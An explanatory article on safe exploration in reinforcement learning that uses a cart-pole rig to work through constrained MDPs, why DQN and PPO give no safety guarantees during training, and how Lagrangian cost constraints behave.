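# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: limiting risky real-world trials without losing sample efficiency

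## What makes a trial risky, and how is safe exploration measured?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that earned more. Some of the actions it tries turn out badly, and outside a simulator a bad action can wreck equipment or injure someone. Safe exploration means learning by trying new behaviour while keeping the harm done during learning within a set limit. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines the problem as harm "arising from the learning process", which is separate from whether the finished product is safe to use.

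### The basic terms, on a cart with a pole

A small task called cart-pole introduces the vocabulary. An agent pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, from a widely used library of test tasks, describes the *state*, the situation at each moment, with four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two *actions* are pushing left and pushing right. The *reward* is 1 for every step. An *episode*, one run from start to finish, ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed, so a perfect score is 500.

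A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may involve chance, for instance "push right with probability 0.8 when the pole leans right". To compare policies, the agent needs one number for a whole stream of rewards, usually the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one, and a perfect 500-step run has a return of about 99. The *value function* gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a given policy from there on. It is high for a near-vertical pole at the centre of the track and low for a pole at 11 degrees and falling. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* uses pole-balancing to show that the same task can be treated either as episodes that end at failure or as an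 indefinite run with a discounted return.

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Running a policy once on a physical cart-pole is a real trial, and it can do damage because the motor can overheat and the cart can hit the steel stops at the ends of the track. In the software version, a fallen pole does no damage.

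### Why a learner has to take risks

At the start, the agent does not know which pushes keep the pole up. If it always repeated the best action it had found so far, it might never find a better one. It therefore has to explore, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes as taking actions that do not look ideal on current information but help the agent learn about its environment. The simplest method, ε-greedy exploration, takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. With ε at 0.1, a 500-step trial contains about 50 random choices, and the method makes them even when the cart is close to the stop. More sophisticated exploration is not necessarily safer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that a strategy which pursues one exploratory plan over many steps could do more harm than random actions. On the rig, random pushes largely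 cancel out, while an agent that consistently follows a plan to explore the end of the track will drive the cart all the way to it.

Most of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that every mistake is recoverable. Formally, it assumes ergodicity, which means that from any state, some policy leads to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observed that most physical systems break this assumption. A crashed robot helicopter, for example, cannot get itself flying again. Resetting the agent at the start of each episode also makes mistakes recoverable, because the agent doesn't have to undo them itself. On the cart-pole rig, a technician has to do the reset, and it may be impossible if the axle is bent.

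A good final policy therefore does not mean that training was safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car, where superb driving later does not compensate for a crash now. Training can also be safe when the finished policy is not, and vice versa. A policy that took 300 collisions to train may never collide again, while training without a collision may yield a policy that fails in a state it seldom met. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field broadly enough to cover safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so a method labelled "safe reinforcement learning" may aim at either or both. Standard algorithms, including the popular model-free methods DQN and PPO, aim at neither. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement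 Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) still names this lack of guarantees as a major obstacle to using reinforcement learning where safety is critical.

### What "safe" can mean

The standard formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds a second signal, the cost, which records harm separately from reward. Writing J(π) for the expected discounted reward of policy π and C(π) for its expected discounted cost, the problem is:

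maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ]  subject to  C(π) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

where d is the budget. The separation matters. If a collision merely subtracted 50 points from the reward, a policy that earned 60 extra points by colliding would count as an improvement. With a separate cost no amount of reward buys a larger budget.

The weakness of a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is that it limits only expected cost, which can be the same for policies with very different risks. Suppose each step in a forbidden zone has a cost of 1, the limit on expected cost per trial is 1, and discounting is ignored. One policy spends exactly one step in the zone in every trial. Another avoids the zone in 99 trials out of 100 and spends 100 steps there in the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of 1, so both satisfy the constraint. But if a single step in the zone destroys the rig, the first policy destroys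 it in every trial and the second in about one trial in a hundred.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collected seven common ways of writing the constraint. Five of them cover the ground here:

| Criterion | Condition | On the cart-pole rig |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost (the CMDP) | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d | Overheating averages out below the budget |
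| Joint chance constraint | P(any unsafe state during the trial) ≤ δ | At most one trial in 100 hits a stop |
| Expected cost at every step | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t | The limit applies at each moment, still on average |
| Total cost, almost surely | P(Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ d) = 1 | No single trial goes over budget |
| Cost at every step, almost surely | P(cₜ ≤ d) = 1 for every t | The motor never exceeds its rated temperature |

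The first two rows are related because the probability of entering the unsafe zone at least once can never exceed the expected number of steps spent there. A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of any unsafe step can therefore cap the expected count at 0.01 and use CMDP methods. This substitute constraint can reject policies that meet the original one. For example, a policy that goes wrong in one trial out of 200, but then stays in the zone for 100 steps, has an acceptable 0.5% chance of failure but an expected count of 0.5, which is far over the cap. Mestres and colleagues make the same point in general form, noting that an expected-cost constraint can imply a probabilistic one but the two are not equivalent.

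A limit on states also has to account for what happens next. A cart at 2.3 units that is moving outward fast is still inside the permitted range, but no push can stop it before it leaves. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that satisfy the limits now from "feasible" states, from which the policy will keep satisfying them.

These conditions limit exploration only if they apply to the policies used during training. A designer can instead require only the final policy to meet them. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the stricter requirement that constraints hold almost surely even during training, which protects the rig while the agent learns.

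### Five measures, two learners

Experiments report safety and performance during learning in several ways. The number of violations counts the trials whose cost went over budget. The worst cost is the largest cost in any single trial. Regret is the reward lost by running the learner's policies instead of the best permissible one, π\*. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, sum it over all N episodes,

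Regret(N) = Σₙ [J(π\*) − J(πₙ)],  with C(πₙ) ≤ d in every episode n,

and so tolerate poor performance along the way but no breach of the budget. Simple regret looks only at the policy that comes out at the end. Sample efficiency is how few real trials the learner needs to reach a given performance.

These measures can disagree. In an invented example, two learners each run 100 trials on the rig, where the best permissible policy has an undiscounted score of 500. Each step with an overheated motor costs 1 point, hitting a steel stop costs 40, and the budget is 5 points per trial. The bold learner starts from nothing. It scores 100 in each of its first 20 trials, hitting a stop in four of them, then scores 500 in each of the remaining 80 at no cost. The cautious learner starts from a hand-written controller and scores 420 in each of its first 60 trials and 480 in each of the last 40. It lets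 the motor overheat for six steps in each of ten trials.

| Measure | Bold learner | Cautious learner | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials over budget | 4 | 10 | Bold |
| Worst cost in any trial | 40 | 6 | Cautious |
| Regret summed over 100 trials | 8,000 | 5,600 | Cautious |
| Regret of the final policy | 0 | 20 | Bold |
| Trials needed before scoring 475 | 20 | 60 | Bold |

An author could favour either learner by choosing which row of the table to report. The results also depend on the target and the number of trials averaged. With a target of 400 instead of 475, the cautious learner succeeds on its first trial, while the bold one still needs 20 trials of practice. The bold learner's average cost is 8 over the first 20 trials but 1.6 over all 100, which is well within the budget. The table's comparison also holds only if the rig survives. If the first collision with a stop destroys it,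 the bold learner never reaches its 80 perfect trials, and worst cost is the only useful row.

Theoretical guarantees also need scrutiny. Wendl and colleagues criticise earlier methods whose proofs cover only simple regret, which measures the final policy, since performance during exploration can then be arbitrarily poor. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes *relaxed* feasibility, where the returned policy may slightly exceed the budget, from *strict* feasibility, where it must stay within the budget, so trial counts under the two definitions are not comparable.

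### Why no learner is safe without prior knowledge

A learner faces a machine with two untried buttons. One starts the machine and the other destroys it, but the learner cannot tell which is which. A second machine is identical except that the buttons are swapped. Before the first press, the two machines look the same to the learner, so it presses the left button with the same probability p on both. It survives one machine with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, so it cannot guarantee a survival chance above one half. A better algorithm cannot raise this limit because it has no information to use. Over ten such choices in a row, the best survival chance any learner can guarantee is 1 in 1,024. Refusing to press either button is safe only if waiting is harmless, which the learner would also have to know, and it teaches the learner nothing about the buttons.

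Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a much more general result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. It covers agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally, given the situation they are in by then, in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never stop exploring, because it can never rule out every environment in which an untried course of action leads to something better. Unless the true environment offers near-maximal reward forever, every event therefore either happens or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to bring about, with probability 1. When the event is the agent's own destruction, this means the agent eventually ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

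Cohen and colleagues read this as a sign that the problem is fundamental and will not fade as the technology improves. That seems right for an agent that starts without ruling out any possibility about its environment. But an engineer working with a cart and a pole can rule out nearly all of them, so the theorem is better evidence of how dangerous it is to explore without prior knowledge than of what will happen to any particular machine.

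Access to a mentor does not by itself make exploration safe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) scored a learner by the product of its per-step chances of avoiding catastrophe. Under this strict but fitting measure, a 99.9% chance at each step gives a score of about 61% after 500 steps. They showed that, in general, a learner either keeps querying its mentor at a steady rate or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn, and advice for one situation carries over to similar ones, both the extra risk and the rate of queries can shrink to zero.

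Every method of safe exploration therefore relies on prior knowledge or assumptions. It may assume a starting policy already known to be safe, such as the controller that runs the plant today. It may rely on records of past behaviour, or on a simulator and a bound on how far the simulator departs from reality. It may also assume smoothness, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. Smoothness makes it possible to infer from one measurement that some untried actions are safe. If a motor reached 60 degrees at a certain push, the limit is 70, and the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees per extra newton, then pushes up to 5 newtons stronger are safe. But if the true figure is 4 degrees per newton, a push 5 newtons stronger could heat the motor to 80 degrees. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) relies on smoothness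 in this way. Its algorithm starts from points known to be safe and expands cautiously outward, using a statistical model to judge which neighbouring points are also safe.

Records and simulators are most useful for training a dynamics model, a function fitted to past steps that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The model makes predictions even for situations unlike anything in its data, so we also need an estimate of how uncertain those predictions are. A common way to get one is to train an ensemble, which is several models fitted to the same records from different random starting points. Where data are plentiful, the models agree closely and might predict a tilt of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees after a given push, but where data are missing, they might predict −1, 6 and 14. The spread is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks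 as data arrive. More data will not remove the uncertainty caused by vibration in the track.

Wendl and colleagues formalize this idea. Their agent keeps a set of plausible models, all within βσ of the central prediction, where σ is the estimated uncertainty and β is a safety multiplier. It judges safety by the model in the set that predicts the worst outcome. The guarantee depends on the set containing the true model, which agreement within an ensemble does not prove, because its models can share the same errors.

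### How the idea took shape

*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) already contained several of these ideas. The work was led from Siemens and dealt with controlling gas turbines. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and strong humming damages the turbine. The group called a transition *fatal* if its reward fell below a threshold, here −1, and a state *supercritical* if no policy was guaranteed to avoid a fatal transition from there.

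Their small simulation shows that such states can earn a high reward even though the turbine can no longer be saved. At each step, the humming is multiplied by twice the new fuel level, which can fall by at most 0.05 per step. Arriving at a fuel level of 0.9 and humming of 3 earns a reward of 2.92. Even if the controller then cuts fuel as fast as it can, the humming climbs to 5.1, 8.2 and 12.2 over the next three steps, and the rewards fall to 1.92, 0.00 and −3.60.

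Hans and colleagues proposed a safety function, which estimates the worst reward that would follow an action, and a backup policy, which leads the agent back to known states whenever it reaches an unknown one. In their tests, the agent explored much of the state space without a fatal transition, even when the backup policy was learned from only 324 recorded steps. The resulting data were enough to learn a policy with the optimal average reward of 1.166. The simulation had only two state variables and no randomness, so these results show that the design can work but give little evidence about more complex or random environments.

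Moldovan and Abbeel defined safety by the agent's ability to return instead of by a reward threshold. A policy is δ-safe if, whenever someone calls the agent back, a return policy gets it home with probability at least δ. They also showed why more obvious definitions fail. Labelling individual states or actions as safe is not enough, because the same action can be harmless once but disastrous when repeated. A guarantee that some way back exists does not help if the agent does not know which way it is. Planning with the average of several plausible models also fails, because a policy can be safe in the average model but unsafe in the individual models. Finding δ-safe policies is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and they therefore imposed a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. This condition may rule out the best exploration plan, but in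 simulated tests, including one on Martian terrain, their agent explored better than classical methods that ignored safety.

In 2015, García and Fernández sorted work on safe reinforcement learning into two branches. One changes what the agent optimises, for example by adding a constraint or penalising variance. The other changes how the agent explores, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk. They concluded that in high-risk environments an agent cannot entirely avoid bad states without outside knowledge, because an agent exploring at random has to visit a state before it can label it as bad.

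*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the topic to a wider audience a year later, using the example that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a book instead of a tiger. It noted that engineers often get by with hard-coded rules, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground, but that this works only when the designers can list everything that might go wrong. Its proposed alternatives included human demonstrations, exploration within bounds from which a trusted policy can recover, and exploration in simulation, which is similar to the later practice of screening policies on a surrogate model. According to the paper, some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary.

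The 2024 sequel, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, found a gap in this list. It examined accidents involving self-driving vehicles and traced them less to the technical function of the safety features than to people's failure to engage with those features. In one case, US investigators named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause.

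## Why do DQN and PPO guarantee so little about their trials?

Deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) are widely used model-free methods, which learn from trials without learning to predict what the environment will do next. DQN estimates how good each action is and usually takes the best one. PPO adjusts the probability of each action directly. Neither has a cost signal or a budget in its standard form, so a collision counts only as lost reward, and the agent learns about that loss by colliding.

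### How DQN learns

DQN estimates the action value Q(s, a), which is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, the agent compares its estimate with a target, built from the reward r and its own estimate of the best it can do from the next state s′:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose a push on the cart earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.99 and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 80. The target is then 80.2. If the old estimate was 70 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 71.02. If the pole falls, there is no next state, and the target is just the final reward.

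Q-learning, the older method behind DQN, keeps these estimates in a table with one entry for each state and action. A table cannot cover the cart-pole exactly, because its four state numbers vary continuously, so DQN uses a neural network instead. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such networks to play seven video games from the screen image. The algorithm in its later, standard form repeats five steps:

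1. The agent chooses an action ε-greedily, using its current value estimates.
2. It stores the state, action, reward and next state in a *replay buffer*.
3. It draws a random batch of stored steps and computes a target for each.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to bring the estimates closer to the targets.
5. At regular intervals it copies the weights into a *target network*, which stays frozen between copies and supplies the next-state values for step 3.

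The replay buffer lets the agent learn from each experience many times. It also mixes old steps with new ones, because training only on the latest steps can create feedback loops that make the estimates diverge. The target network keeps the targets fixed for a while, so they don't change with every update to the main network.

Some choices that suit video games would be dangerous on a machine. Mnih and colleagues turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1 so that the same settings would work for all seven games. On the cart-pole rig, hitting a steel stop (a reward of −39) would then count the same as running the motor warm (a reward of −1). Their buffer kept only the latest million frames and sampled them uniformly. With batches of 32 and one update per stored step, the agent draws each step about 32 times before overwriting it, even if that step is the only recorded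 crash.

### What random exploration costs

Suppose every episode passes through one state with two actions, one of which causes a failure, and ε is 0.05. The agent acts at random there with probability 0.05, and half of its random choices cause a failure. Even if its greedy choice is always right, each episode fails with probability 0.025, which comes to about 20 failures over 800 episodes. The chance of getting through all 800 without a failure is less than one in 500 million.

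The usual schedule makes this worse because ε starts high. In the Atari experiments, it fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed there. If ε falls steadily from 1 to 0.05 over the first 200 of the 800 episodes, the expected number of failures rises from 20 to about 68. The count also rises with the number of dangerous states. With ten such states per episode and ε at 0.05, about 22% of episodes would include at least one ruinous choice, if the agent could continue after a ruinous choice.

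A smaller ε means fewer random failures but slower learning. In a small experiment in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025), the learner's policies improved more slowly as ε shrank but ended closer to the optimum, and with no exploration the algorithm did not converge. An engineer can set ε to zero after training to protect the finished product, but this does not make the training trials safer.

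### What the convergence theorem guarantees

In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the algorithm's estimates converge to the optimal action values with probability 1. The theorem requires bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and infinitely many tries of every action in every state.

The last condition applies to ruinous actions too, so an agent that satisfies it drives the cart into the steel stop infinitely often, which no real rig would survive. Watkins and Dayan acknowledged that the condition might seem strong, but pointed out that with the theorem's random rewards and transitions, no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy under a weaker one. The theorem also doesn't cover DQN, because DQN uses a network instead of a table. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail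 to converge correctly with representations other than a table.

Even where convergence holds, it applies to the agent's estimates and not to its behaviour while learning. In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) prove that in tasks where the agent tries to reach a target, the greedy policies, which always take the best-looking action, eventually become optimal. They point out that the policy the agent follows during training does not, because with a fixed ε it keeps taking random actions forever. In their experiments they set ε to 1, so every action was random, which was harmless because the environments were software.

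According to *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021), tabular Q-learning needs on the order of |S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁴e²) samples in the worst case to estimate every value to within an error e, for a problem with |S| states and |A| ≥ 2 actions. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ is 100 million. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this number of samples is 1/(1 − γ) times the best achievable rate, or 100 times at γ = 0.99, and connects the gap to a bias in how Q-learning computes its targets.

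### Why DQN overrates actions

The bias comes from the maximum in the target. Suppose two pushes are both worth 10, but the network estimates them at 12 and 8. The errors average zero, but the target uses the larger estimate, 12. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that errors from any source have this effect. If m actions have the same true value, and the estimates are right on average but have a mean squared error of C, the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). In the example, C is 4 and m is 2, so the bound is 2, which matches the error.

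The network overrates actions by different amounts in different states, and the targets pass these errors back to earlier states, where they can change the ranking of actions. If it overrated every action equally, the ranking would stay the same and the errors would do no harm. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's estimates with the returns its policies earned in six Atari games. The estimates were consistently too high, sometimes vastly, and in the two games with the most extreme errors, scores dropped when the overestimation began.

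Double DQN reduces overestimation by using the main network to choose the next action and the target network to score it. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) explain in *Deep Double Q-learning* that this only partly solves the problem, because the target network is an older copy of the main network and the two tend to make the same mistakes. Their algorithm, which trains two value functions on different batches, reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN in 47 of 57 games.

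On a real machine, overestimation can cause failures unrelated to ε. If the network overrates a hard push near the end of the track, the agent will choose that push even when it isn't exploring at random, and the estimate may not fall until after a collision.

### How PPO learns

PPO trains a network that outputs the policy itself. For the cart-pole, the output might be "push right with probability 0.5". For a motor with continuously variable force, it is usually the mean and spread of a bell curve. The agent draws its action at random from these probabilities, so exploration is part of the policy, and a bell curve gives every force the motor can deliver some chance of being chosen.

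*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop with two phases. First the agent runs its current policy for a fixed number of steps. Then it makes several passes over that batch to adjust the policy, and starts again with fresh data. To decide which way to adjust, it estimates the *advantage* of each action it took, A = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action was than the policy's average return from that state. If the average is 60 and a push was worth 63, the advantage is 3.

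The obvious next step is to make actions with positive advantages more likely, but the estimates come from the old policy's trials and become unreliable as the policy changes. PPO therefore tracks the *probability ratio* ρ, the new policy's probability for the action divided by the old policy's, and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) A)

where "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Take a push with an old probability of 0.5 and an advantage of 3. Raising its probability to 0.6 brings the ratio to 1.2 and the contribution to 3.6. Raising it to 0.9 still contributes 3.6, so there is no reason to go further. For a push with an advantage of −3, lowering the probability from 0.5 to 0.4 improves the contribution from −3 to −2.4, and going lower gains nothing.

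In that second case, the agent unlearns dangerous actions more slowly. If every update lowered the probability exactly to the clipping limit, PPO would need 18 updates to bring a ruinous action from 0.5 to below 0.01. With 50 trials per update, each meeting the dangerous state once, the agent would fail about 123 times before then.

PPO still learns much better with clipping than without it. Schulman and colleagues tested variants of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with the limits above averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty, the average was −0.39, because the trained policy did far worse than the random one it started from on one task, a running robot called half cheetah.

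### Why clipping does not limit the damage

Clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio further past its limit, but it doesn't stop the ratio from moving. The same network weights determine the action probabilities in every state, so even after one sample reaches its limit and stops influencing the update, the other samples in the batch can still change the weights and push its ratio further out. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, proved that this can happen when a certain condition holds. They checked more than a million samples from benchmark tasks, and the condition held for 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task. On almost all tasks they saw ratios above 4, although the intended maximum was 1.2.

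Even if the ratios stayed within their limits, the new policy could still move far from the old one. The usual measure of that change is the KL divergence, which is infinite when the new policy never takes an action that the old one sometimes took. Suppose a policy pushes left with probability 0.4, coasts with probability 0.2 and pushes right with probability 0.4, and the batch contains only a left push from this state. If the new probabilities are 0.4, 0 and 0.6, the sampled ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence is infinite because the new policy never coasts. Wang and colleagues proved that with three or more actions, or with Gaussian policies, bounding the sampled ratio does not bound the KL divergence.

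Small changes also compound. If a policy takes a ruinous action 1% of the time, one update can raise that to 1.2% within the clipping limit, and ten such updates raise it to about 6%.

Engineers use additional measures to keep PPO stable. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists adaptive learning rates and early stopping among the tuning PPO needs to prevent its performance from collapsing. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes clipping as "not a hard trust region or a safety guarantee". A trust region is a zone around the old policy that an update may not leave.

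PPO's clipped objective has theoretical guarantees of steady improvement and convergence, but only for idealised updates with exact advantages. The guarantees come from a general theory of policy updates developed in *Mirror Learning* (2022), and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that the clipped objective fits this theory. *Mirror Learning* also observes that PPO stabilises training on a wide variety of tasks but fails to constrain the size of its updates. More recent proofs avoid this problem by adding assumptions or restricting the case. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) assumes a limit on the KL divergence at every step within an update. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves convergence for a simplified PPO in a setting where the ratios never reach the clipping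 limits, so clipping plays no part in the result.

### The bound behind TRPO

PPO is a simpler successor to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which does rest on a theorem about the loss of return. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved that

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C·D,  with C = 4γA_max / (1 − γ)²

J is the true expected return, and L is a prediction of the new policy's return that uses the states the old policy visited. D is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage. If each update maximises the right-hand side exactly, the expected return never falls.

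At γ = 0.99, the penalty factor C is 39,600 times A_max. Suppose A_max is just 1 and the KL divergence is 0.01, which corresponds to changing the probability of a push from 0.50 to 0.57. The bound then allows the true return to fall 396 points short of the prediction. A discounted return on the cart-pole can't exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing here. Limiting the shortfall to one point would require a KL divergence below about 0.000025, so the probability of the same push could rise only from 0.500 to 0.504.

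"Trust Region Policy Optimization" says that the theoretical penalty leads to "prohibitively small steps". Its practical algorithm replaces the penalty with a limit on the average KL divergence over the states visited, set to 0.01 in the robot experiments. This average can stay small even when the policy changes drastically in a rare state. If the cart spends 0.1% of its time next to the steel stop, the policy there could go from choosing the ruinous push half the time to choosing it practically always, and the average would still be about 0.01. The theorem also assumes exact advantages, while a real learner has to estimate them from a limited number of trials.

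With all of these problems solved, the bound would still protect only expected return, which can rise even as collisions become more frequent.

### Failures as training data

DQN and PPO learn which pushes are dangerous only from the reward signal, so they must cause some collisions before they can avoid them. But a network can generalise, so a collision at one speed may lower the value of a similar push at a slightly different speed.

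One collision is rarely enough to teach an agent to avoid the next, because its effect on the value estimates spreads slowly back to earlier states. Chang and Bansal measured this on a benchmark called firewire, where the target is at least 76 steps from the start. Every episode reached the target, but after 280 million samples ordinary Q-learning updates had not raised the value estimate at the start above zero. Replaying each episode in reverse order brought the error to zero within 215 samples. Penalties spread through the same updates as rewards, so an agent that needs to slow down 76 steps before a crash may crash many times before its value estimates for the early states fall.

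PPO also discards its data. Its advantages and ratios refer to the policy that collected the batch, so after a few passes the batch is out of date and the agent has to run new trials. This is called on-policy learning, and it means that PPO uses the data from a crash in only one round of updates. DQN is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions chosen by earlier versions of itself, and it keeps a crash in its buffer until newer steps push it out.

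Schulman, Wolski and colleagues trained PPO for a million steps on each of seven test tasks. A machine that makes 50 decisions a second would have to move continuously for about five and a half hours to take that many steps, not counting resets. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained each Atari agent for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at the console's 60 frames a second.

### The same algorithm, a different outcome

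Two training runs can also produce very different policies when they differ only in the *random seed*, the number that determines the network's initial weights and every random choice afterwards. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" (TRPO) reports a single run on each Atari game and notes that performance "varies substantially from run to run", but does not measure by how much, for lack of time.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on half cheetah with the same settings. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues showed that conclusions from average scores over a few runs often changed when they accounted for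 statistical uncertainty.

Studies still normally use few runs. Nagarajan and colleagues used five seeds per game in 2025. That can be enough to compare average scores over 57 games, but it is too few to estimate the risk of a bad run precisely. If all five runs go well, the true share of bad runs could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 good runs in a row. Someone who trains on a physical machine usually gets one run and can't know beforehand whether it will go well.

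### Training in a simulator, and on real robots

An engineer could reply that PPO doesn't have to fail on the real machine, because it can be trained in a simulator. Collisions there do no damage, a million steps take little time, and the engineer can train with many seeds and keep the best policy. All the PPO experiments by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues were simulated. After training, the engineer can also switch off the random sampling, so that the policy always applies its most probable force.

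Training in simulation is a good way to avoid failures on the real rig during training, and it is often the right choice. However, it moves the risk to the first real trials, where friction, delays and wear may differ from those in the simulator. A failure rate of one in 10,000 in simulation is evidence about the real rig only to the extent that the simulator resembles it. If the engineer then lets PPO continue learning on the rig, it will again take random actions and make unbounded updates.

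Model-free learning directly on robots is still possible. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou et al., 2018) trained a small four-legged robot to walk from scratch in about 400 episodes, or two hours, without a simulator. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) reduced the time to about 20 minutes for a larger four-legged robot, helped by a carefully tuned low-level controller that kept the joints within a limited range. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2024) taught robot arms assembly and other delicate tasks in 1 to 2.5 hours each, starting from human demonstrations and with a person correcting the robot during training.

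All of these projects used off-policy methods rather than PPO. Like DQN, these methods learn from a replay buffer, which is a large part of why so few trials were enough. The results show that real-world training can be quick when the robot survives its mistakes. The hardware, the controller and the human operator provided the protection, and the learning algorithms put no limit on how badly a trial could go.

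## Does adding a safety constraint to PPO make training safe?

Engineers can add a separate cost signal to PPO and set a limit on total cost, which turns its task into a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The usual methods produce much safer final policies than PPO does, but they do far less to make the training trials safe, because they measure a policy's cost by running it.

### A price on harm

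The most common approach, the Lagrangian method, merges reward and cost into one objective:

J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

J is the expected reward, C the expected cost and d the budget. The multiplier λ acts as a price per unit of cost. With a fixed price, this would amount to subtracting a penalty from the reward, and the designer would have to guess the right penalty. The Lagrangian method instead adjusts the price after each batch of trials:

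λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d))

Here Ĉ is the average cost measured in the batch and η is a step size. The Lagrange multiplier rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. PPO-Lagrangian uses PPO's clipped updates to maximise the combined objective.

Suppose the budget is 25, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0. Suppose also that at each policy update, pursuing reward adds 10 to the average cost and each unit of λ subtracts 10.

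| Batch | Average cost | Excess over budget | New λ | Effect of the next policy update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | +5 | 0.5 | +5 |
| 2 | 35 | +10 | 1.5 | −5 |
| 3 | 30 | +5 | 2.0 | −10 |
| 4 | 20 | −5 | 1.5 | −5 |
| 5 | 15 | −10 | 0.5 | +5 |
| 6 | 20 | −5 | 0 | +10 |

Batch 7 has a cost of 30 again, and the cycle repeats. The penalty weight stays at zero until the first violation, and the cost keeps rising after the first correction because the weight is still too low. By the time the weight peaks, the cost is already falling, so the policy becomes more cautious than it needs to be. The average cost over the six batches is 25, but three of them exceed the budget.

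A common remedy is to use a PID controller, a tool from engineering, which adds one term to the penalty weight for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing. In the example, adding just 0.05 times the current excess changes the costs to 30, 32.5, 26.3, 21.9, 22.8 and 25.5. The swings shrink, but the first three batches still exceed the cost limit.

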